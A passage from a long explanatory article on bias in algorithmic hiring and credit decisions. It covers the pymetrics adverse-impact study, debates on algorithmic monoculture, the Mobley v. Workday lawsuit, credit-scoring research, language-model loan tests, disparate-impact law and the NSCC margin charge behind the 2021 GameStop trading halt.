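| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the positions it flags. Of the 772 positions they could test for adverse impact against Black applicants, 136 failed without the correction and 82 with it. The lower figure is safer for judging pymetrics as a whole, but a regulator investigating a single employer would run far fewer tests and might reasonably start from the uncorrected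 result.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial gaps. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. To add hypothetical numbers, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 62% of the White applicants for warehouse jobs, but only 35% and 55% for finance jobs. The pooled rates are 52.5% and 58.5%, a ratio of 0.90, but the ratio in finance is 0.64, and the warehouse recommendations don't help Black applicants who want to work in finance.

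In the pymetrics data, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after the correction, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rare, and fewer than 2% of positions showed adverse impact against women.

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black people, and 26% of all applications from Black people went to such positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 19% and 15%. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. All these figures use the corrected results.

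Only 38% of applicants reported belonging to one of the four groups in the table. The researchers expect their results to understate the problem, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. These omissions are a good reason to think the number of people affected is too low, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be wrong in either direction, depending on whether people who reported their race scored differently from those who did not.

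Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at pymetrics wanted to exclude Black or Asian applicants. The games did not ask about race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company's training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. It is unclear why gaps appeared anyway. Patterns of play may act as proxies for race, as other facts may have been proxies for foreign descent in the Dutch tax authority's model. Applicants may also have differed from the people in the data pymetrics used to check for bias. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model similarly showed bias when the city tried it on live applications.

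### Rejected everywhere

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that it will lead to systemic rejection, in which every employer rejects the same person. A biased manager at one company cannot cause this, because applicants can still be hired elsewhere.

At least 42 of pymetrics' models served more than one company, so anyone who applied to two of those companies for the relevant positions received the same score twice, though few people did. Usually, companies used different models but the same information about the applicant, because pymetrics stored the results of the applicant's games and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired could therefore have those results used in their job applications for most of a year.

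Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people.

Whether 4% is high depends on how often ten rejections would occur if the decisions were independent. Raising the average rejection rate to the tenth power gives too low a figure, because rejection rates vary widely between positions. Suppose one person applies to two positions with 80% rejection rates, and another applies to two with 20% rejection rates. If the decisions are independent, their chances of being rejected twice are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Squaring the overall rejection rate of 50% gives only 25%.

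Bommasani and colleagues avoid this error. For each applicant, they multiply the rejection rates of the positions that person applied to, (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₖ), where *s* is now the share of applicants that each position's model recommends. They then average the result over everyone who made the same number of applications. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications they examined, and the overall difference was much too large to be chance.

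However, a rate above the baseline is not necessarily a fault. If some people are better suited to work than others, competent employers will tend to agree about them, and some applicants will be rejected everywhere even if no employers share software. Without data on job performance, the researchers cannot distinguish justified agreement from shared error.

The pymetrics researchers compare their results with an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent some 83,000 fake applications to 108 large American companies, which used a mixture of human and automated screening. Systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the rate expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may be peculiar to centralised screening. The comparison is weak support for this because the economists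 designed their fake applicants to be equally appealing. With no strong or weak candidates for the companies to agree about, one would expect roughly this result.

### Sending everyone to every model

Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same gameplay, the researchers could find out how applicants would have fared elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their results through every suitable model, which gave outcomes for 939 people and 495 models. Nobody in the sample was rejected by every model, and even the least successful person got 52 recommendations, about 11% of the total.

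Nobody would apply for all 495 jobs, many of them in the wrong country or profession, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had already assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed them. The researchers then drew random sets of models from those lists. People needed 25 applications before the risk of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

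A determined applicant can therefore usually get past the software somewhere by submitting more applications, but a recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter. About 84% of the people in the data applied through pymetrics just once, though they may have applied for other jobs through other suppliers.

The records end in 2022. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as they did that year, according to Stanford HAI, partly because AI tools make applications easy to send. This makes it harder for employers to do without automated screening. It is still unclear whether newer tools that read CVs behave like the pymetrics games.

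### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the fear of systemic exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan had himself raised a concern about monoculture earlier. In 2021, he and Jon Kleinberg published an influential model in which employers who all choose the same superior algorithm can end up with worse staff than if each had used its own.

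Their main argument is that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If all firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until the jobs are filled. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

If nothing is known about the algorithms, an applicant is no more likely to go without a job when firms share one algorithm than when they use separate ones. For example, two firms might each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate goes without a job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the same candidate goes without a job in 12, so the probability is one third in both cases.

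Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether a shared algorithm is worse than a mixture for whole groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another, a shared algorithm would exclude some group, while a mixture might give someone from each group a job. But if no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude an entire group. A mixture still could, because a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up jobless if each firm's algorithm ranks a different candidate first.

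These are good arguments against the claim that shared software causes unemployment, but they are weaker against the findings from pymetrics. In the model, each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available, so people lower down the ranking move up as others find jobs. A pymetrics client had a fixed cut-off and, on average, well over a thousand recommended applicants for a position, so it had little reason to reconsider anyone below the cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the first screening is worth little to someone who does not get the job. That may be true of one application, but a person whom the software rejects everywhere has no chance to impress a recruiter. The total number of jobs stays the same, but the software's mistakes repeatedly harm the same people.

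They consider a version of this worry, that the same people might be out of work year after year. Any decent algorithm, they say, will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so rankings will change. But the pymetrics games measured general mental traits, which a new qualification would hardly alter, and the results stayed on file for 330 days. A mixture of algorithms can be more rigid than it appears. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B is left out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is left out again.

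Another advantage of a single algorithm is that it is easier to check. For example, the researchers in the pymetrics study obtained screening records for 156 employers from one company. If each employer had relied on its own managers' judgement, no such records would have existed.

### Better candidates or more of the same

In Hedden and Raghavan's view, the stronger objection to monoculture is that it wastes information. They tested this with simulations of 1,000 candidates. Each candidate had a true value drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and firms could estimate it only with random errors of about half that size. In an ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, while in the alternative each firm made its own. In a third arrangement, an ensemble, every firm received the average of the separate estimates.

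The ensemble produced the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and the ordinary monoculture did noticeably worse. A shared error about a good candidate affects every firm, but when errors are independent, another firm may recognize a candidate the first one missed. The ensemble does better still because it averages all the estimates for every decision.

In a further simulation, firms learned from the people they hired. There were 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, and in each round the firms chose whoever looked best on the evidence so far. Firms that started with the same evidence lost more through poor choices than firms that started with different evidence, and they ended up less able to identify the best candidates. The ensemble again made the best choices overall.

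Antipov (2026) reported the work on a Russian news site in October, in *Один ИИ для всех работодателей оказался не так опасен, как считалось* ("One AI for all employers turned out less dangerous than thought"). He concluded that the loss of independent judgements may be more dangerous in the long run than mass automatic rejection. This goes a little further than the paper, whose authors think market pressure would limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its competitors' software has overlooked.

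The ensemble shows that employers can share an algorithm without losing information, but it is much less useful as a plan. Rival employers would have to pool their data and assessment methods, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may not be feasible. Their simulations also favour the mixture by assuming that separate algorithms make independent errors, although real algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

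### Compared with human recruiters

Human recruiters share errors too. Research that Hedden and Raghavan cite shows that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. In the experiment with 83,000 fake applications, Kline, Rose and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions, so removing the software would not produce a neutral process. The 7% cannot be compared directly with the 10.6% at pymetrics, because the economists compared otherwise similar applicants, while the adverse-impact test compares everyone who applied.

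Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, and by Bo Cowgill, which suggests that employers who follow algorithmic recommendations can find better or less conventional candidates. They also cite a study of a large company by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone. The effect seems to depend on the algorithm and on how recruiters use its output.

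The design of a screening algorithm can affect how diverse the selected candidates are. Hedden and Raghavan describe a study that compared two approaches using interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. "Greedy" algorithms ranked candidates only by their estimated quality. Another algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, so a candidate about whom the company knew little could rank above a safer choice. It selected a more diverse group because there was more uncertainty about candidates from minority backgrounds. An employer with few Black staff has little evidence about how Black applicants will perform, and a greedy algorithm gives no weight to gathering more.

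The pymetrics study does not show whether software or people are fairer, because it has no record of how recruiters would have treated the same applicants. The researchers' statement for Stanford HAI that such tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes beyond their evidence. They did establish that the tools can produce substantial adverse impact even when their maker tries to prevent it, and that the usual average may not reveal it.

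### Proving bias without intent

The leading American lawsuit over such software is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him hundreds of times, and alleges that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that another tool can learn which groups an employer disfavours and then recommend fewer people from them. Workday denies discriminating, and the title of ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* quotes its response.

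Mobley at first also alleged intentional discrimination. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim but allowed his disparate impact claim to proceed, as University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains. Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argued that it had acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in July 2024. If Mobley's theory succeeds, a supplier could be liable for a biased tool even if neither it nor its customers wanted to exclude anyone.

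In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. Mobley had only to make a substantial allegation that a common policy, the use of Workday's tools, had affected the whole group. Lin did not find that the software discriminated. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) notes that courts apply a lenient standard at this stage and examine the evidence more closely later.

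Workday has since disputed whether the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not, HR Dive reports, but the court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in an earlier dispute. Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed in March 2026, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). A higher court could still decide against the applicants after a trial. The Trump administration has also ordered a review of disparate-impact liability, so federal agencies may do little to help.

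The dispute has now moved from law to evidence. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse a separate request for nationwide class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

- Customers decide whether to switch the tools on and how to configure them, and their own managers decide whom to reject.
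- For the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, nothing shows that the tools ever scored them.
- The data that the applicants' lawyers obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

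The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at every employer and rejections in both groups are therefore little evidence. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the tools. The missing ages are a much more serious obstacle, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without them. The pymetrics researchers could calculate one only because some employers had allowed the company to ask applicants about their race.

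Applicants who sue under disparate-impact law do not have to prove a motive, but they must find out for themselves whether an algorithm scored them and obtain data on thousands of other people who applied for the same job. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found bias that the average had hidden, but this method also makes a joint lawsuit harder. If every position needs its own analysis, Workday can argue that the applicants have thousands of separate complaints instead of one. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

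## Credit scoring and loan decisions

Banks began using statistical credit scoring in the mid-twentieth century, decades before employers had hiring software, partly to counter prejudice in lending. Before then, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), credit managers relied on intuition and typically would not lend to a woman unless a man co-signed.

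In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Differences in income, debt and credit score do not fully explain the gap. Prejudice among loan officers might explain the rest, but a credit model can also produce a gap like this without anyone intending it.

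### From a file to a price

A credit file lists a person's loans, what they owe and whether they paid on time. A scoring model learns from earlier borrowers which features of a file tended to precede a default, and uses them to estimate the probability of default, *p*, for a new file. The three-digit credit score is usually the same estimate on another scale, a constant minus a multiple of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], so borrowers with a lower *p* score higher.

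The lender then looks for an interest rate that covers its expected losses. On a one-year loan of *L* dollars, it breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)*L* + *pV* = (1 + *c*)*L*

where *r* is the interest rate, *V* is what the lender recovers after a default and *c* is its own cost of funds. Suppose it lends $10,000, would recover $6,000 and pays 4% for its money. The break-even rate is 4.4% for a borrower with a 1% risk of default, 6.3% at a 5% risk and 15% at a 20% risk. Higher rates also make default more likely, because the payments are larger, so for some applicants no rate is profitable and the lender refuses.

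A lender that grants a loan eventually learns whether its estimate was accurate, but it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The next version of its scoring model is therefore trained only on people the old one accepted. The Dutch tax authority at least examined the applications that its model scored as risky, so it could have discovered its mistakes. A refused applicant also loses the chance to add a repaid loan to their credit file. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, call the result "credit score hysteresis", meaning that unequal access to credit now leads to unequal credit records later.

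### Bias, noise and sorting

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 5.5%. Safe borrowers really default 2% of the time and risky ones 10%.

Biased inputs push the estimate in one direction. For example, a safe borrower may have repaid several payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term. Payday lenders do not usually report repayment to the credit bureaus, but unpaid loans often appear in credit files. If the model therefore estimates her risk at 6%, the lender refuses her. Past misconduct can also bias the inputs. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation showed that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similar White borrowers. People default more often on subprime loans than similar people do on better loans, so a model trained on those records could mark the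 same communities as risky even if nobody intends further discrimination.

A noisy estimate may still be right on average. Suppose half of the applicants with nearly empty files are safe and half are risky, and the best available estimate of default risk for all of them is 6%. That figure is the correct average for the group, but it is wrong for every applicant in it. A lender with a cut-off below 6% would refuse them all, including the safe half. With a cut-off of 7%, it would accept them all. Noise therefore does the most damage to safe borrowers when the average applicant's risk is above the cut-off.

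A model that better distinguishes safe borrowers from risky ones can create a gap in approval rates between groups, even when credit files are complete. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, with 70 safe borrowers in one and 50 in the other. A crude model that can't distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones gives all 200 the average default risk of 5.2%, and the lender approves everyone at the same interest rate. A more flexible model correctly separates them, so the lender approves 70 people from one group and 50 from the other, at a lower rate than before, and refuses the rest.

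Correcting the records would help with biased inputs, and gathering more information would help with noise, but neither would narrow the gap in the last example.

### How noisy the scores are

Blattner and Nelson measured the noise in credit scores using the credit reports of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. Because refused mortgage applicants had no repayment record on those mortgages, they checked whether these applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

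The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not default. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

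A model built mostly on data from the majority may fit other groups badly. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight narrowed the gap in accuracy much. The models were less accurate for people with few accounts. The AUC was 0.72 for those with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were roughly twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types explained about half of the accuracy gap. Some of the rest may reflect less stable incomes, which make a first default harder to predict.

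Mortgage lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. In a simulated market where minority applicants' credit scores were as precise as everyone else's, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from creditworthy people whom lenders would otherwise have refused by mistake. The simulation does not show how to score people with short credit histories so precisely, and unstable incomes would remain unpredictable even with a long credit history. The 8 points are better read as an estimate of how much imprecise scores reduce minority approvals than as a forecast of what a reform would achieve.

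The same study gives little evidence that lenders are prejudiced. American regulators examine how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely there just before an examination. Defaults on these extra loans show how risky borrowers at the edge of approval are. If lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers at the edge should have defaulted less often than the others. They defaulted at about the same rate, 6.9% compared with 6.3% for the others. The test covered only refinancing loans in low- and moderate-income areas, so it does not rule out prejudice among other kinds of lenders.

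Later work suggests that the gaps may be larger than they look. Blattner and Nelson inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses, as regulators often do. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that the usual method of doing this makes large errors about Black Americans, and that these errors understate racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%. That figure can't be assumed to hold for mortgages, but misclassifying people tends to make real differences look smaller there too.

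### Who gains from a better model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence on sorting. It uses 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare a logit, a traditional model that adds up the effect of each factor, with a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can pick up combinations, such as a low income mattering more when the credit score is also low. It explained 14% more of the variation in defaults than the logit.

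Fuster and colleagues found that about 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. They then used a more detailed version of the break-even formula to work out what competing lenders would do with each model.

| Group | Would get a loan: logit | Would get a loan: random forest | Interest rate against the average: logit | Interest rate against the average: random forest |
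|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.11 points | −0.12 points |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.08 points | −0.09 points |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.03 points | −0.01 points |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.02 points | +0.06 points |

The better model would let slightly more people from every group borrow, with the largest increase among Black borrowers. But the gap in interest rates between Black and White borrowers would grow from about 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, a Black borrower would pay roughly $300 a year more than a White borrower, up from $210.

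Most of the random forest's unequal effect came from its flexibility, as in the example of the 200 applicants, rather than from using borrowers' other details as a proxy for race. The random forest did predict who was Black or Hispanic somewhat better than the logit. But when Fuster and colleagues added each borrower's race to a traditional model, the gain in accuracy was less than 8% of the gain from switching to the random forest without race.

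The lenders in this study are hypothetical, and everyone in the data had already obtained a mortgage. The study therefore cannot show how the random forest would have treated people whom real lenders had refused, who may have the most to gain or lose.

### The Apple Card

The best-known accusation against a credit algorithm is that it discriminated against women. In November 2019, three months after Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on it was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Hansson blamed sex discrimination and an algorithm that customer service staff could not explain. Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'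 within days.

The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation, reading several thousand pages of company records and interviewing complainants and witnesses. It also ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with similar finances got similar results. The department found no policy of giving women less credit and no unlawful disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision in every complaint by pointing to factors such as debts, income and missed payments.

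The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, people who may spend on someone else's account, so each spouse had to apply separately and was judged on their own credit file. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other had a single card. Couples who shared their money could therefore get different terms, though they had often assumed their terms would be the same.

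The regulator's result rules out a lot, but its question was narrower than the one raised on Twitter. If husbands are more often the ones named on the mortgage, women will tend to have thinner credit files and may get lower limits. A regression that compares women and men with equivalent files will not show that gap. The regulator recognised the problem and warned that lawful scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination. It published no average limits for women and men, so readers cannot tell how large the overall difference was.

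It did find ordinary faults. Goldman Sachs had been under pressure to launch by a set date and was unprepared for customers who were surprised by the model's decisions. The bank made them wait six months before they could appeal, but dropped this rule after the publicity. The law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, so a customer with an unexpectedly low limit had no right to an explanation.

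Goldman Sachs also tried two ways to extend credit to people with thin or damaged credit records. It let some applicants it would otherwise have refused submit their history of buying Apple devices, for a credit limit of up to $2,500. It stopped because the data did not make its decisions more accurate. Another programme gave refused applicants a list of steps, such as paying off overdue debts, that would earn them a card. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. A lender can therefore give refused applicants a way to qualify later, though this programme mainly suits those with debts to pay off.

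### Loan officers and software

The strongest evidence in favour of automation comes from the pandemic, when the US government guaranteed loans to small firms under the Paycheck Protection Program and private lenders chose which firms to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of an earlier version of that paper, adds that Black-owned firms were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement probably counted most.

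The change within the same banks is hard to explain without some human bias or neglect of small customers. Howell and colleagues think both played a part, since automation also made small loans worthwhile and let banks reach more places. But the lenders bore almost no risk of default, so they had little need for credit scores. The study is therefore useful evidence about software that handles paperwork and chooses customers, but much weaker evidence about models that predict who will repay.

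Blattner and Nelson's results suggest a limit to automating mortgage decisions. When lenders in their simulated market could use only the credit score, they wrongly refused more applicants, and the increase was larger among minority and low-income applicants. The other information lenders use, which can include a loan officer's impressions, had partly made up for thin credit files.

### Language models as loan assessors

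About 38% of American mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, for tasks such as sorting documents and scoring risk. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would treat applicants fairly. None of the experiments described here examined a system that a lender had deployed.

Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused and gave each one to four small, freely available models twice, changing the neighbourhood but not the applicant's finances. One version used a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other used a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from heavily Hispanic areas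 of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White areas.

The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, so an applicant would have had more to fix before reapplying. Auditing approval rates alone would not have revealed this. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

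The researchers stated the percentage of minority residents in every prompt, which a lender could leave out, and the four models are far weaker than today's best. Their results show that a model may use such a figure if given one, but they are poor evidence of how often lenders' own systems discriminate. Earlier experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review gave the models the applicant's race directly. In one of them, by Cook and Kazinnik, the models produced larger racial gaps than those in historical lending.

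Names can also affect how language models classify money transfers. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of language models on mortgage paperwork, asked seven models to identify money that had come from abroad. They classed transfers as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the senders had English names and in 52.9% when they had Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names written in Latin letters, although only the name had changed. A lender that questioned every flagged transfer would put some honest applicants through extra checks because of their names.

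### Intent and effect in lending law

American lending law, like employment law, has long recognised both disparate treatment, which is deliberate, and disparate impact, which can be unintentional. A lender can defend a practice that has a disparate impact if it serves a legitimate business need. Morse (2018) gives the example of a lender that cannot see applicants' wealth but knows which high school they attended. The lender may use the high school as a proxy if doing so disadvantages a group only because the school is correlated with wealth. If the school is also correlated with race for other reasons, the defence fails.

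By that standard, noisy scores and finer sorting were always hard to challenge, because predicting default is a lender's most obvious business need. An applicant had a better chance by showing that another model would have predicted default equally well with a smaller gap.

Outside housing, disparate-impact claims against lenders are now largely unavailable at the federal level. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contained an "effects test" for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it on 22 April 2026, and the agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, says that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never taken that position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. American Banker's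 *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* explains that lenders face no federal penalty under the new rule for unintentional discrimination by an algorithm. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, published in August 2026.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and still applies, though two lawsuits seek to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the other case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association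 of community developers filed on 29 October. Decades of official practice support the challengers, but the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well rule for the agency.

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has accepted (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB's new Regulation B rule does not change that. People refused a credit card or a car loan have no such alternative in federal law and must rely on state law. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal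 law forbids (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). The concern has some basis, since a lender that wants to narrow a racial gap has to measure it. But measuring a gap and choosing a fairer model is different from deciding an individual application by race, and a lender that never measures will not know whether its model has a gap.

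## The clearing house margin call behind the GameStop trading halt

A clearing house stands between buyer and seller until a trade settles. Every day it has to judge whether a stockbroker could fail within the next two days, and demand enough collateral to cover the loss. On 28 January 2021, one of these demands led the broker Robinhood to stop its customers from buying shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, though many people blamed hedge funds for the halt.

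GameStop shares had averaged about $17 in December. Amateur investors on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets had noticed that professional funds were betting heavily on a fall by selling borrowed shares, which they would have to buy back later. If the price rose, those funds would have to buy at a loss, and their buying would push the price up further. It reached $483 on 28 January. By then Robinhood, whose phone app was popular with first-time investors, was letting customers sell the shares but not buy them. Other brokers imposed similar limits. The shares closed at $193.60, down 44.3% from the day before.

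### A two-day guarantee

In 2021, American share trades settled two business days after investors placed them. In between, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) guaranteed that the buyer would get the shares and the seller the money. Michael Bodson, chief executive of the NSCC's parent, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), described the system to Congress in *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson* (Bodson, 2021). Trades worth nearly $2 trillion pass through the NSCC on a normal day. The NSCC offsets each member's purchases against its sales, so members need to move only about $35 billion in cash.

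The guarantee is risky when a broker's customers are all buying the same stock. Suppose they have bought a net million shares at $300 each and the broker fails before settlement. The clearing house still owes the sellers $300 million. If it can resell the shares for only $200 each, it loses $100 million. It covers the loss first from the failed broker's margin, the collateral each member must deposit in case it defaults. If the margin doesn't cover the whole loss, the other members may have to share the rest.

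The largest part of the margin is usually a value-at-risk charge, which estimates a loss so bad that a worse one should occur only about 1% of the time. In its simplest textbook form, the charge on a holding worth *V* is

2.33 × *σ* × √*h* × *V*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the daily price change, *h* is the number of days it would take to sell the holding, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 1% of a bell curve. With two days to sell, a $100 million holding with a *σ* of 2% needs about $6.6 million of margin. If *σ* rises to 20%, it needs $66 million, although nobody has bought another share. The NSCC's model is more elaborate, but its charges also rise with volatility, and with the size and concentration of a member's unsettled trades.

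### The charge that Robinhood had not calculated

Robinhood had expected a large value-at-risk charge that morning. It had not expected an "excess capital premium", which the NSCC adds when a member's trading is too large for its capital. The NSCC introduced the premium after the broker Refco went bankrupt, and the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2006) gives the formula. Let *C* be the main part of a member's margin requirement and *K* its excess net capital, roughly the readily available capital it holds above the legal minimum. If *C* is greater than *K*, then

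premium = (*C* − *K*) × *C*/*K*

In the official example, a member with a requirement of $11.4 million and capital of $10 million pays a premium of 114% of the $1.4 million difference, or about $1.6 million. If its requirement rises to $20 million, the premium rises to $20 million.

Robinhood's clearing subsidiary had excess net capital of about $487 million at the end of 2020, and its value-at-risk charge on 28 January was about $1.3 billion. The formula gives (1.3 − 0.487) × (1.3 ÷ 0.487), or nearly $2.2 billion, which roughly matches the premium the NSCC charged. The calculation is approximate because *C* can include some smaller items and the NSCC may have used a later capital figure.

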